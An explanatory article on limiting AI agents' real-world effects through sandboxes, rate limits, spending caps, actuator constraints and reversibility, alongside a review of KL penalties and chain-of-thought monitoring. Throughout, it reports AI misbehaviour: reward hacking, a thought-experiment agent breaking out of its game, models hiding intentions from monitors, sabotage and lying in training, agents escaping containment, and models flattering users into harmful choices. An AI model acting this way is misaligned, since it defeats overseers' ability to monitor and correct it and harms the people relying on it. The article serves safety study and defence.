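# Bounding the consequences of AI systems: sandboxes, reversibility, resource ceilings, rate limits and actuator constraints

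## What bounding consequences means

Consequence bounding means using controls outside an AI system to limit its effects on the world, such as payments, file deletions, sent messages and robot arm movements. These limits apply whatever the system computes or learns. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this problem since the early 1970s, when the untrusted programs were ordinary software. The problem matters more now that companies connect AI systems to mailboxes, file stores and payment services.

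Suppose an online shop lets an AI system handle refunds. The system reads a complaint, looks up the order, writes out its reasoning and decides on an amount. Nothing restricts the reasoning, so the system may consider refunding every order the shop ever took, or conclude that one customer deserves £10,000. But the payment software, a separate program that the system cannot edit, pays at most £50 per refund from a £500 float that only staff can top up. Unless staff add money, the shop can lose no more than £500, whether the cause is an honest mistake, a fraudster's message or a deliberate attempt to empty the account. These limits do not make the refunds correct, and the system could still issue ten wrong refunds of £50.

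Someone other than the system has to choose the £50 and £500 figures. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, calls this arrangement "bounded delegation". Accountable people decide in advance which actions the agent may take, which need review first and which nobody may delegate, and they revisit those decisions as evidence comes in. If the refund system could raise its own cap, the shop couldn't rely on the cap to protect it from the system's bad judgement.

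### Agents, tool calls and training

The refund system is an agent, an AI system that acts in several steps through tools or machines. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by producing one token after another. On its own, the model produces only text.

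A program called the harness connects that text to the outside world. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, for example to refund £30 on an order. The harness passes it to the payment software and returns the response to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and uses "action space" to mean everything the agent can reach through its tools and permissions. The intermediate reasoning that the model writes between the complaint and the tool call is its chain of thought, which staff can read but which does not itself move money.

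A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that a system uses to choose its next action. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and developers then adjust it towards the behaviour they want. For agents, they often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Reward is one kind of learning signal, the feedback that training uses to change the system.

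*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical, very capable system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers, with the game's score as its reward. It starts by running and jumping. If it explored thoroughly, it would also find the game's programming errors, which human players have already used to skip levels and even to run arbitrary code. Running arbitrary code can raise the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field holds. If the software around the game copies the score into a wider field, a still higher score becomes possible, and the system's search for it would extend beyond the game to the computer that hosts it.

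The player in this thought experiment is far more capable than any system of 2016. But the same exploration that makes the system good at the game also leads it to the way out. Developers could penalise a policy for straying from familiar play, although the system might then lose some of its skill. Consequence bounding instead restricts what the host computer lets through, without changing how the system explores.

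Another, more general reason to put the limit outside the AI system is that engineers can understand such a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a critical system. Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding how the system works inside, but they do not understand machine learning systems well enough to do this. A payment limit, for example, is a few lines of conventional software that an engineer can read.

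### Where the inside ends

The idea depends on being able to separate internal from external state. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the separation a precise form, for the purpose of insuring agents one action at a time. Chen splits the state of the environment into an internal and an external part. The external part consists of components that a contract lists: financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and the like. An action bears a side effect when it meets two conditions:

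- Taking the action, compared with doing nothing, changes the probabilities of what at least one listed component will look like at the next step.
- The agent cannot undo that change by itself, freely and at once, within time and cost limits that the contract fixes.

Payments, refunds, database writes, sent emails and code deployments count as actions in Chen's sense, but "internal reasoning, hidden deliberation, and token generation" do not. The refund agent has therefore acted if it sends £30, but not if it only considers paying out £10,000.

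Chen's category is narrower than external effects in general. It excludes any effect that the contract does not list, so if a contract covers the shop's ledger but not its outgoing mail, an abusive letter would not count. It also excludes deleting a file that the agent can immediately restore itself, even though another program may have needed the file while it was gone.

Bounding an AI system's consequences does not penalise its reasoning, but the system will notice which actions are blocked, and its reasoning may change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, observes that isolation changes what the model has to reason about by removing irrelevant material and dangerous options from view. A small experiment in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) also suggests an effect on reasoning. An agent working under permission checks, validation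 and confirmation steps completed 23 of 25 tasks, while the same model without them completed 17 and made two unsafe changes to data. The paper attributes the difference to the structured feedback that the checks returned to the model. The sample is small, and the gain may come more from good error messages than from the limits themselves, but the result is some evidence against the assumption that bounds always reduce performance.

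### Five mechanisms

Five mechanisms do most of the work, and each caps a different quantity.

- **Sandbox (reach).** An isolated environment restricts which files, networks, credentials and machines a program can reach, so the refund agent can open the order records and not the payroll.
- **Resource ceiling (total use).** A fixed total of compute, money, time or storage runs out, as the £500 float does.
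- **Rate limit (speed).** A cap on the number of actions per unit of time, say five refunds in any hour, means that emptying the float takes at least an hour, during which somebody may notice.
- **Actuator constraint (kind and size of action).** An actuator is whatever turns a system's output into an effect, which may be a motor, a valve or a software tool; the shop's refund tool accepts amounts up to £50 and pays only to the card that bought the goods.
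- **Reversibility (permanence).** The shop holds each refund for a day before releasing it, so that staff can cancel it while the money is still there and the customer has not yet heard of it.

When a request hits one of these limits, Chen's design allows the software to refuse it, pass it to a person, or substitute a safe default chosen beforehand, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

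None of the five methods replaces the others. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, defines sandboxing as an isolated environment in which a tool can operate without affecting the broader system. But a refund has to affect the broader system. When the shop gives its agent a working payment tool, it deliberately makes an exception to the isolation, so it needs some other limit on what the agent can do with that tool.

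Designers therefore nest the limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a hierarchy that runs from a sandbox around the process, through file isolation and network restrictions, to rate limits on calls to other software and finally budget caps. The hierarchy is meant to catch actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, which approving each action separately would miss. It limits reach, speed and total use but has no separate layer for reversibility. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on making agents' actions recoverable, gives a reason to add one. A check before an action can prevent damage but can examine only the request, while a check afterwards can examine the actual result but may come too late. Delaying the point at which an effect becomes permanent can give the later check time to prevent lasting damage.

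Tight limits reduce an agent's capability, and the *Two-Dimensional Framework* aims for the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still finish its task. But limits can also allow an agent more freedom. For example, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has a mode in which it works without asking for approval, and the paper attributes that mode to the sandbox, which restricts the damage the agent can do.

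### From confinement to tool-using agents

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) first stated the problem clearly, as one about leaks. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer stops the program from reading any other files, it may still pass that data to the program's owner. It can write to a file that the owner collects later, encode information in the bill for its services, or vary how much it computes between disk operations so that another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication.

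Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, but he judged this "quite impractical". His second rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. To block covert channels, the supervisor (the operating software in charge of the machine) can force the program's visible behaviour to match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down. Because this may take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could limit the channel's capacity instead. For example, a sufficiently standardised bill carries only a few bits or tens of bits.

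That is a small example of consequence bounding, since the customer accepts that an effect will occur and caps its size. Lampson also noted that confinement is only a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. His disk example implies that computation itself leaves traces other programs can detect, so internal and external state are never completely separate.

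Around 2010, writers on advanced AI began to worry that a confined program might be smarter than its keepers. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from runaway growth in machine intelligence while people still got some benefit. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. Answers also affect the outside world once a person acts on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the confined AI in role-play and talked people playing its gatekeepers into releasing him, although they had money to lose. A game between humans is weak evidence about machines, but it does suggest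 counting the operator as part of the boundary.

Babcock and colleagues brought the discussion closer to ordinary computer security in 2016. They wanted a container in which researchers could safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability. The container had to block unintended channels, keep the system from falsifying its own logs, shut it down when checks failed, and restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. They graded mechanisms as light, medium or heavy by how much they burdened the developer. Restricting a system to multiple-choice answers stops it from persuading people to release it, but is heavy because it removes most of the system's usefulness.

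In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treated AI boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing and described it as a tool for testing, with no promise of long-term safety. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical. The escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet in 2026 strengthened that doubt.

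These proposals mostly assumed a laboratory system that people wanted to study or question. Companies, however, deploy tool-using agents for their external effects. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) lists what such agents do: call other software, edit files, send email, update calendars and move money. A refund agent that could have no external effects would be useless to the shop. Designers now have to decide which effects to allow, in what amounts and how fast, rather than try to block them all.

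### What the literature calls it

"Consequence bounding" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The work goes under many names, and searching for only one will miss most of it. Older names include confinement, boxing, containment and capability control. Control engineers call it runtime assurance, and researchers who apply limits while a system is still learning call it safe reinforcement learning.

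Papers on agents from 2026 use several more terms. "Least privilege" is an old security principle under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. *Capability Minimization* applies it to tools, so that an agent sees a tool only if the task requires it and trusted evidence authorises its use. "Bounded autonomy" means limits on what a company's agent may do inside business software. "Blast radius" usually means the damage that one failure can reach, though its exact sense varies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and every agent a budget. An agent's blast radius is then the set of resources within its permissions whose scores fit within its remaining budget. If each agent that delegates work passes on no more than its own permissions and budget, no agent can have a larger blast radius than the one that delegated to it. This guarantee depends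 on the accuracy of the scores, which the infrastructure assigns at deployment. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), "blast radius" means a security distance between two actions, and the paper limits which pairs of actions a single agent may hold or acquire through its influence on others.

LaPosta's *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary* uses a similar term, "consequence boundary", for a threshold for deciding when people may delegate to a conversational system at all. This threshold does not limit what the system can do afterwards.

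## Choosing between limiting effects and suppressing divergence

A developer worried about a system's behaviour can limit what the system does, change what it is inclined to do, or do both. The £50 refund cap limits what the shop's agent does. The shop could also retrain the agent so that it seldom proposes a bad refund.

Retraining can add knowledge, for example by showing the agent many refunds that staff judged fair. It can also be used for suppression, which is training or penalising a system so that it stops producing some thought, output or change of policy. Suppression often targets internal divergence, the departure of a system's reasoning, exploration or policy from a reference such as an earlier model. Staying near the earlier model seems safe because developers know how it behaves, but a penalty on departure discourages new skills as well as new ways to cheat, as in the Super Mario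 example.

### The KL penalty

The standard penalty on divergence is meant to curb reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task its developers intended. Some errors are hard to avoid because any reward that developers can compute is only a proxy for what they want. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026), most earlier work addresses reward hacking with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. This subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

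For a single decision, write π for the new policy and π₀ for the base policy. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

where the sum runs over every possible action a. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), and the developer chooses the number β to set the price of departure.

Suppose the base policy gives some action a probability of 0.001, and training produces a policy that always takes it. Every other term in the sum is zero, so the divergence is ln(1/0.001) = ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A policy that takes the action half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, diverges by about 2.8 nats.

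This calculation doesn't account for the consequences of the action. If the refund agent starts to open every reply with an unusual greeting, the penalty is 6.9 nats. The penalty is the same if it starts to delete the shop's order records, provided the base policy gave both actions the same probability. The payment cap, by contrast, doesn't restrict the greeting, however unusual, but blocks a £10,000 refund even if the base policy would have made one every day.

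*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, explains reward hacking using the form of the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective. That policy gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the proxy reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the proxy reward. For example, if β = 0.1 and the proxy scores a wrong refund 0.2 higher than an equally likely right one, the optimal policy makes the wrong refund e², or about 7.4, times as often.

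How much harm this does depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets optimal policies become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mainly a warning about rewards developers may use later.

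Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the penalty, as developers apply it to language models, compares the probabilities of actions and ignores the situations those actions lead to. They instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there, and they replace KL with another measure of divergence, χ². Their method led to better results on the true objective, which was not used in training, in every setting they tested: simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and a language model. It brings the penalty closer to consequences, as do penalties for side effects or blocked actions, but it still measures departure from a base policy, not the size of a loss.

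### When the base policy is an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the base policy can itself be the weak point. A developer would like to keep the system's behavior close to that of trusted people, but has only a model that predicts what those people would do. Suppose staff never delete order records, but the model that imitates them gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A new policy that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, even though it will sometimes delete records.

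Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that staff will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, because the event has not yet occurred. The longer explanation therefore keeps a share of the weight that depends only on how much longer it is.

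A reinforcement-learning agent can wait for the event and then act out the longer explanation. Its total KL divergence stays below a bound made up of a small constant and the description lengths of the reward function, the event, and a number that combines the agent's target reward with the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The bound does not depend on how safely the staff behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the paper proves that it takes extraordinarily long to run out of them.

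Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model, both as the base policy and to write a student's part in a conversation. They trained an agent to write the teacher's part and rewarded it for the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a separate program. Instead of a penalty, they gave the agent a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

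With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student did the same, and the scoring program scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more of these replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained a few silent exchanges, the base model predicted more silence, and continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly force this pattern, though it used nearly all of them trying.

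A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy would do with a probability of about one in 22,000, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The paper therefore advises developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

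The evidence is limited because the researchers analysed only three runs at each budget, and the resulting behaviour was a teacher's rudeness, which is far from catastrophic. The runs show that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour while using little of its KL budget, but they do not confirm another step of the theory, that the policies with the highest reward are simple. Cohen and colleagues also do not reject KL limits. Under a finite KL limit, an action that is impossible for the base policy stays impossible. Total variation distance, the other measure they examined, lacks this property.

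Their remedy is a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible explanation of the data would give it. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks a person for help. Nobody knew how to build such an imitator efficiently. Ebtekar and Cohen later proposed a different design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a very large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could gain little by trying anything new and could lose a great deal. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted "mentor" policy takes over. The paper proves that if L is large enough, the agent will not bring about a given simply describable event before a mentor does. The work is only theoretical so far, and no computer can run the agent exactly as defined. The agent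 also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and it might create a successor without the same safeguard.

### What the penalty costs in learning

The KL penalty also restrains learning that developers want. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models that reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of similar projects, reports that the developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty held the policy too close to the starting model, after which scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Two other projects in the survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains.

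*APO* (2025) measured both effects in models that handle images as well as text. The model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks without the penalty, but did better on general tests with it because it forgot less of what it already knew. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the model in training. This keeps training stable and lets learning continue, but the policy can move arbitrarily far from the original base over many replacements, so the penalty no longer keeps it close to a model that people have examined.

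Dropping the KL penalty is less risky when software can check the answer, as with a sum, than when a trained model judges it. Ackermann and colleagues warn of reward hacking in the second case and propose a substitute for the penalty. Their method favours policies whose reward changes little when training alters the network slightly, because reward hacks often occur at narrow peaks of reward. It outperformed the KL penalty across their language-model experiments, but they do not show that it avoids a broad region where the reward is wrong.

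### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer can also penalise the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The forum post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* discusses 2025 work in which OpenAI found that this can teach the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it does not show this reasoning to automated graders during reinforcement learning.

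In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally scored the models' reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

This practice reflects a broader argument that suppression can remove the information developers need to correct a system. Training that penalises the visible sign of a fault may remove the fault, or it may remove only the sign. In the second case, the system looks safer, but developers have lost the evidence that would have led them to the fault.

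Many researchers accept this argument for written reasoning. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that in July 2025 about forty of them, from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, signed a paper calling the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise a related but wider concern in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that a system which modifies itself may keep behaving acceptably while corrections affect it less and less, for example because it learns each correction as an isolated exception. They support this with theory and a small synthetic study, and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

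The measurements test only part of the argument. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully less informative, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. More recently, TNW reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited what outsiders could see to improve the model's capabilities. Since the cause is unknown, the Astra result does not show that suppression makes reasoning harder to read.

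Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that training can hide a fault. They started from an earlier finding, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which seemed to fix the problem. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

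The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. In another test, they trained models on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous fish recipes. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Coding cues could also still bring out misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations.

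None of these remedies is a KL penalty or a penalty on reasoning, so the results do not show whether those methods hide faults in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues also note that the remedies often made misbehaviour rarer even when the cue was present, and may still be worth using. But a developer who uses them can no longer trust a clean result on the standard questions.

### What containment leaves in place

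Limits on effects have the opposite weakness, because they do not change what the system has learned. If the refund agent has learned in training to deceive whoever scores its work, the £500 float limits the shop's losses, but the agent will still be deceptive if the shop later raises the cap or another company uses the same model without one.

The best evidence for this objection is a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model's reward hacking led to deception and sabotage. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, summarise the study as showing that misalignment spread to both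 safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. A sandbox around the programming environments could have contained the cheating, but the model would still have kept what it learned from it.

The remedies had mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues note that further training on human feedback after the hacking left a model that misbehaved in some contexts but not others. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions state that the hack is allowed so that the model does not learn that only a bad assistant would do it. According to The Decoder, strict instructions against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

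The study supports changing what a system learns more than it supports suppression. Inoculation leaves the hack in the training data and changes what the model learns from it, while the attempt to forbid the hack backfired. Eshuijs and colleagues add that the study is hard to reproduce or extend to other models because it used closed models and reported few training details.

Inoculation has limits too. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on three sets of bad training examples, and each time the models behaved well on standard questions. But a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even if it was innocent or had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

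Wang and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that sandboxes and monitoring establish what a system does now but not whether people can still correct it after it has changed itself. The point is fair, but it also applies to behavioural training, and it is a reason to combine limits with other methods rather than abandon them.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 follow that pattern. While using a model built for long-running tasks internally, the company saw failures that its tests had missed and paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)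 described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment together at every stage of training.

### When each choice fits

Limits on effects work best when harm comes through a few kinds of action that software can count or block, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. They also suit training in which developers want the policy to diverge from the base model, because they don't penalise new ways of solving a problem. They do little when good and bad actions look the same from outside. A £30 refund passes a shop's cap whether the customer is honest or a fraudster, and only better judgement by the agent or a check by a person can distinguish the two cases.

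A KL penalty makes more sense when the base policy already behaves acceptably, new situations resemble those in its training data, and the policy could exploit flaws in a learned reward model. It is a poor sole protection against rare disasters, since it penalises them like any other rare action. Penalising written reasoning is harder to justify, because text that nobody outside the company reads or acts on has no external effect. The penalty therefore prevents little direct harm and may deprive the developers of their best evidence.

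If the same model will serve many customers or gain permissions over time, its developers cannot rely on the limits of any one deployment, so they also need to correct what it has learned.

A system's text can also be harmful in itself. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for bad decisions. In one case, a 23-year-old who hoped to become a fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained model told her to go for it. The system moved no money and deleted no files. A rate limit would reduce how many people get such advice but would not improve it. A filter on outgoing messages could block the advice only if it could recognise bad advice that the user likes, which the reward in this experiment failed to do.

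In cases like this the model's inclinations matter most, and they are hard to predict. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a life coach (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more when giving general advice (+0.81). Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would go wrong. Staying close to the starting model did offer some protection, because each model learned only from answers it had written itself. If a model seldom wrote harmful advice, training had little of it to reinforce. Training on text from other sources bypasses this protection.

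## Setting the largest acceptable loss

Before setting any limit, an organisation has to decide the largest loss it can accept. It can start by listing everything the system can change in the outside world. For each effect, it should record a cap, a way to find out that something has gone wrong, and a named person who can stop it.

Suppose the online shop opens an American branch, where a second refund agent works in dollars. Its list might look like this:

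| Effect | Cap | How staff detect a problem | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $20 each | Alert on unusual totals in the payment ledger | Head of payments |
| Change to an order record | 50 records a day, old values kept | Log of values before and after | Database administrator |
| Deletion of a customer account | None allowed; the agent files a request | Alert on any attempt | Database administrator |
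| Email to a customer | One per complaint, to the address on the order | Daily sample, complaints | Head of customer service |
| Reading customer records | Only the customer who complained | Access log | Privacy officer |

If nobody can fill in a cell, the shop isn't ready to give the agent that tool. The person named in the last column needs to be able to disable the tool directly, since asking the agent to stop may not work. That person also has to be reachable whenever the agent is running.

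The classification in *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) can help fill in such a list. It sorts actions into seven classes by whether they move money (and how much), bind an outside party, or change stored data (and whether the change can be undone). Each of the four riskier classes has its own safe substitute, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out.

The list should describe effects rather than tools, because one tool can have many effects. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a table was sent through a general-purpose database tool. When the software classified the command by its tool, it estimated the risk at 230 units instead of 1,000, and the deletion went ahead.

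### The basic bound

The list makes it possible to calculate a worst case. Suppose the agent takes at most N actions before somebody stops it, no action loses more than L, and the share of each loss that nobody can recover is at most u. Each action then adds at most L × u to the unrecovered loss, so

worst-case loss ≤ N × L × u.

If the American agent can issue 100 refunds of up to $20 before staff stop it, and 30% of the money is unrecoverable, the bound is 100 × $20 × 0.30 = $600. For an agent with several kinds of effect, the worst case is the sum of the bounds calculated this way for each kind.

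L has to include everything an action can cost. If each wrong refund also incurred an unrecoverable $5 bank fee, the fees would add another $500 to the refund losses of up to $600.

A rate limit reduces N, and so does a quick response from staff when something goes wrong. An actuator constraint, such as the $20 maximum, sets L. Reversibility reduces u. A resource ceiling limits the product of N and L, so a $500 float would lower the bound from $600 to $150. A sandbox prevents some effects entirely, which removes their rows from the list. A cap on L alone does not limit the total loss, because an agent that can issue unlimited $20 refunds can lose any amount.

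The recovery estimate is usually the least reliable of the three numbers. A shop would probably base it on past mistakes, most of which involved honest customers who returned the money when asked. A fraudster who has found a way to trigger refunds will withdraw the money at once. Recovery is therefore likely to be worst in the case the bound is meant to cover. The loss is $1,200 if 60% of the money is unrecoverable and $2,000 if all of it is.

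A cautious shop would check that it could survive losing $2,000, and wouldn't rely on recovery to reduce the loss to $600 until it had tested recovery under bad conditions. If it can't afford to lose more than $600 even with no recovery, it has to stop the agent after 30 refunds or cap each refund at $6.

### Why averages mislead

Expected loss, the probability-weighted average of all possible losses, is a more familiar measure of risk. It is useful for budgeting, but a small expected loss can include a small chance of disaster. Suppose one kind of action has a 1% chance of losing $20, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $2 million. Both have an expected loss of 20 cents, but the shop would hardly notice losing $20 and would have to close if it lost $2 million.

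Insurers add a charge for extreme outcomes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes the premium

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L),

where L is now the uncertain loss on one insured task, E[L] is the expected loss, and θ and λ are multipliers. CVaR₉₅ (conditional value at risk) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. This helps when bad outcomes are fairly common, but it does not separate the two actions above. In both, the worst 5% of cases contain the whole expected loss, so CVaR₉₅ is $0.20 / 0.05 = $4 for each. The largest possible loss does separate them, at $20 against $2 million.

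A loss that is unlikely in any single action also becomes likely if the action is repeated enough times. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, consider an action with probability p of causing an irreversible loss. If the agent takes it N times and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in 10,000 and N is 10,000, that chance is about 63%.

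Shu and Wei conclude that AI systems should have no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure or selling off large holdings. This sets N to zero in the bound for the actions with the largest L. Nobody then has to estimate p, which is difficult for an event that has never happened, but somebody still has to decide which actions to forbid.

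### Many copies, one flaw

Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, because a message that fools one will probably fool the others. If the shop runs 40 branches, each with its own refund agent and $600 bound, the company could lose $24,000 in the worst case.

The chance of losing that total depends on whether the agents' failures are independent. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing completely in a given month. The chance that all 40 fail together is 10⁻⁸⁰ if the failures are independent, but 1% if every failure comes from one flaw in the shared model. The expected loss is $240 a month in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

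The same problem exists across companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. (Its lead author works for an underwriting company.) An error by one of these three companies could spread quickly to every application that uses its model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Shared software carries a similar risk. One vulnerability that could leak customer data affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

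Trout and colleagues also give reasons to think the danger is modest for now. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and attacks designed to spread across many agents have not yet caused a major loss. A backup is more useful when a model stops working than when it keeps running but makes bad decisions, because in the second case nothing prompts the developer to switch.

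The shop can replace its own agents' 40 separate allowances with one shared total. Chen's design includes a ledger that reserves money in a single indivisible step, so two agents cannot both spend the same remaining budget. No shop can do this for its competitors' agents, and according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same few providers. Insurers currently protect themselves with exclusions, such as for large outages at a model provider, and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

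### Effects without an honest number

Some effects do not fit the formula because nobody can give a defensible value for L. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, nobody can make the recipient forget it, so u is 1. The harm could be nothing, or very serious if the recipient is a violent former partner. Staff can cap the number of records the agent reads, but they cannot control what a reader does with them. Chen sets a budget for reading separate from the budget for losses, and leaves the question of how to price privacy to future work.

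The harm from bad advice, such as encouragement to smoke, is just as hard to price. The person may act on the advice months later, and the company may never hear about it.

Persuasion is the clearest example of how text affects the world through its readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions.

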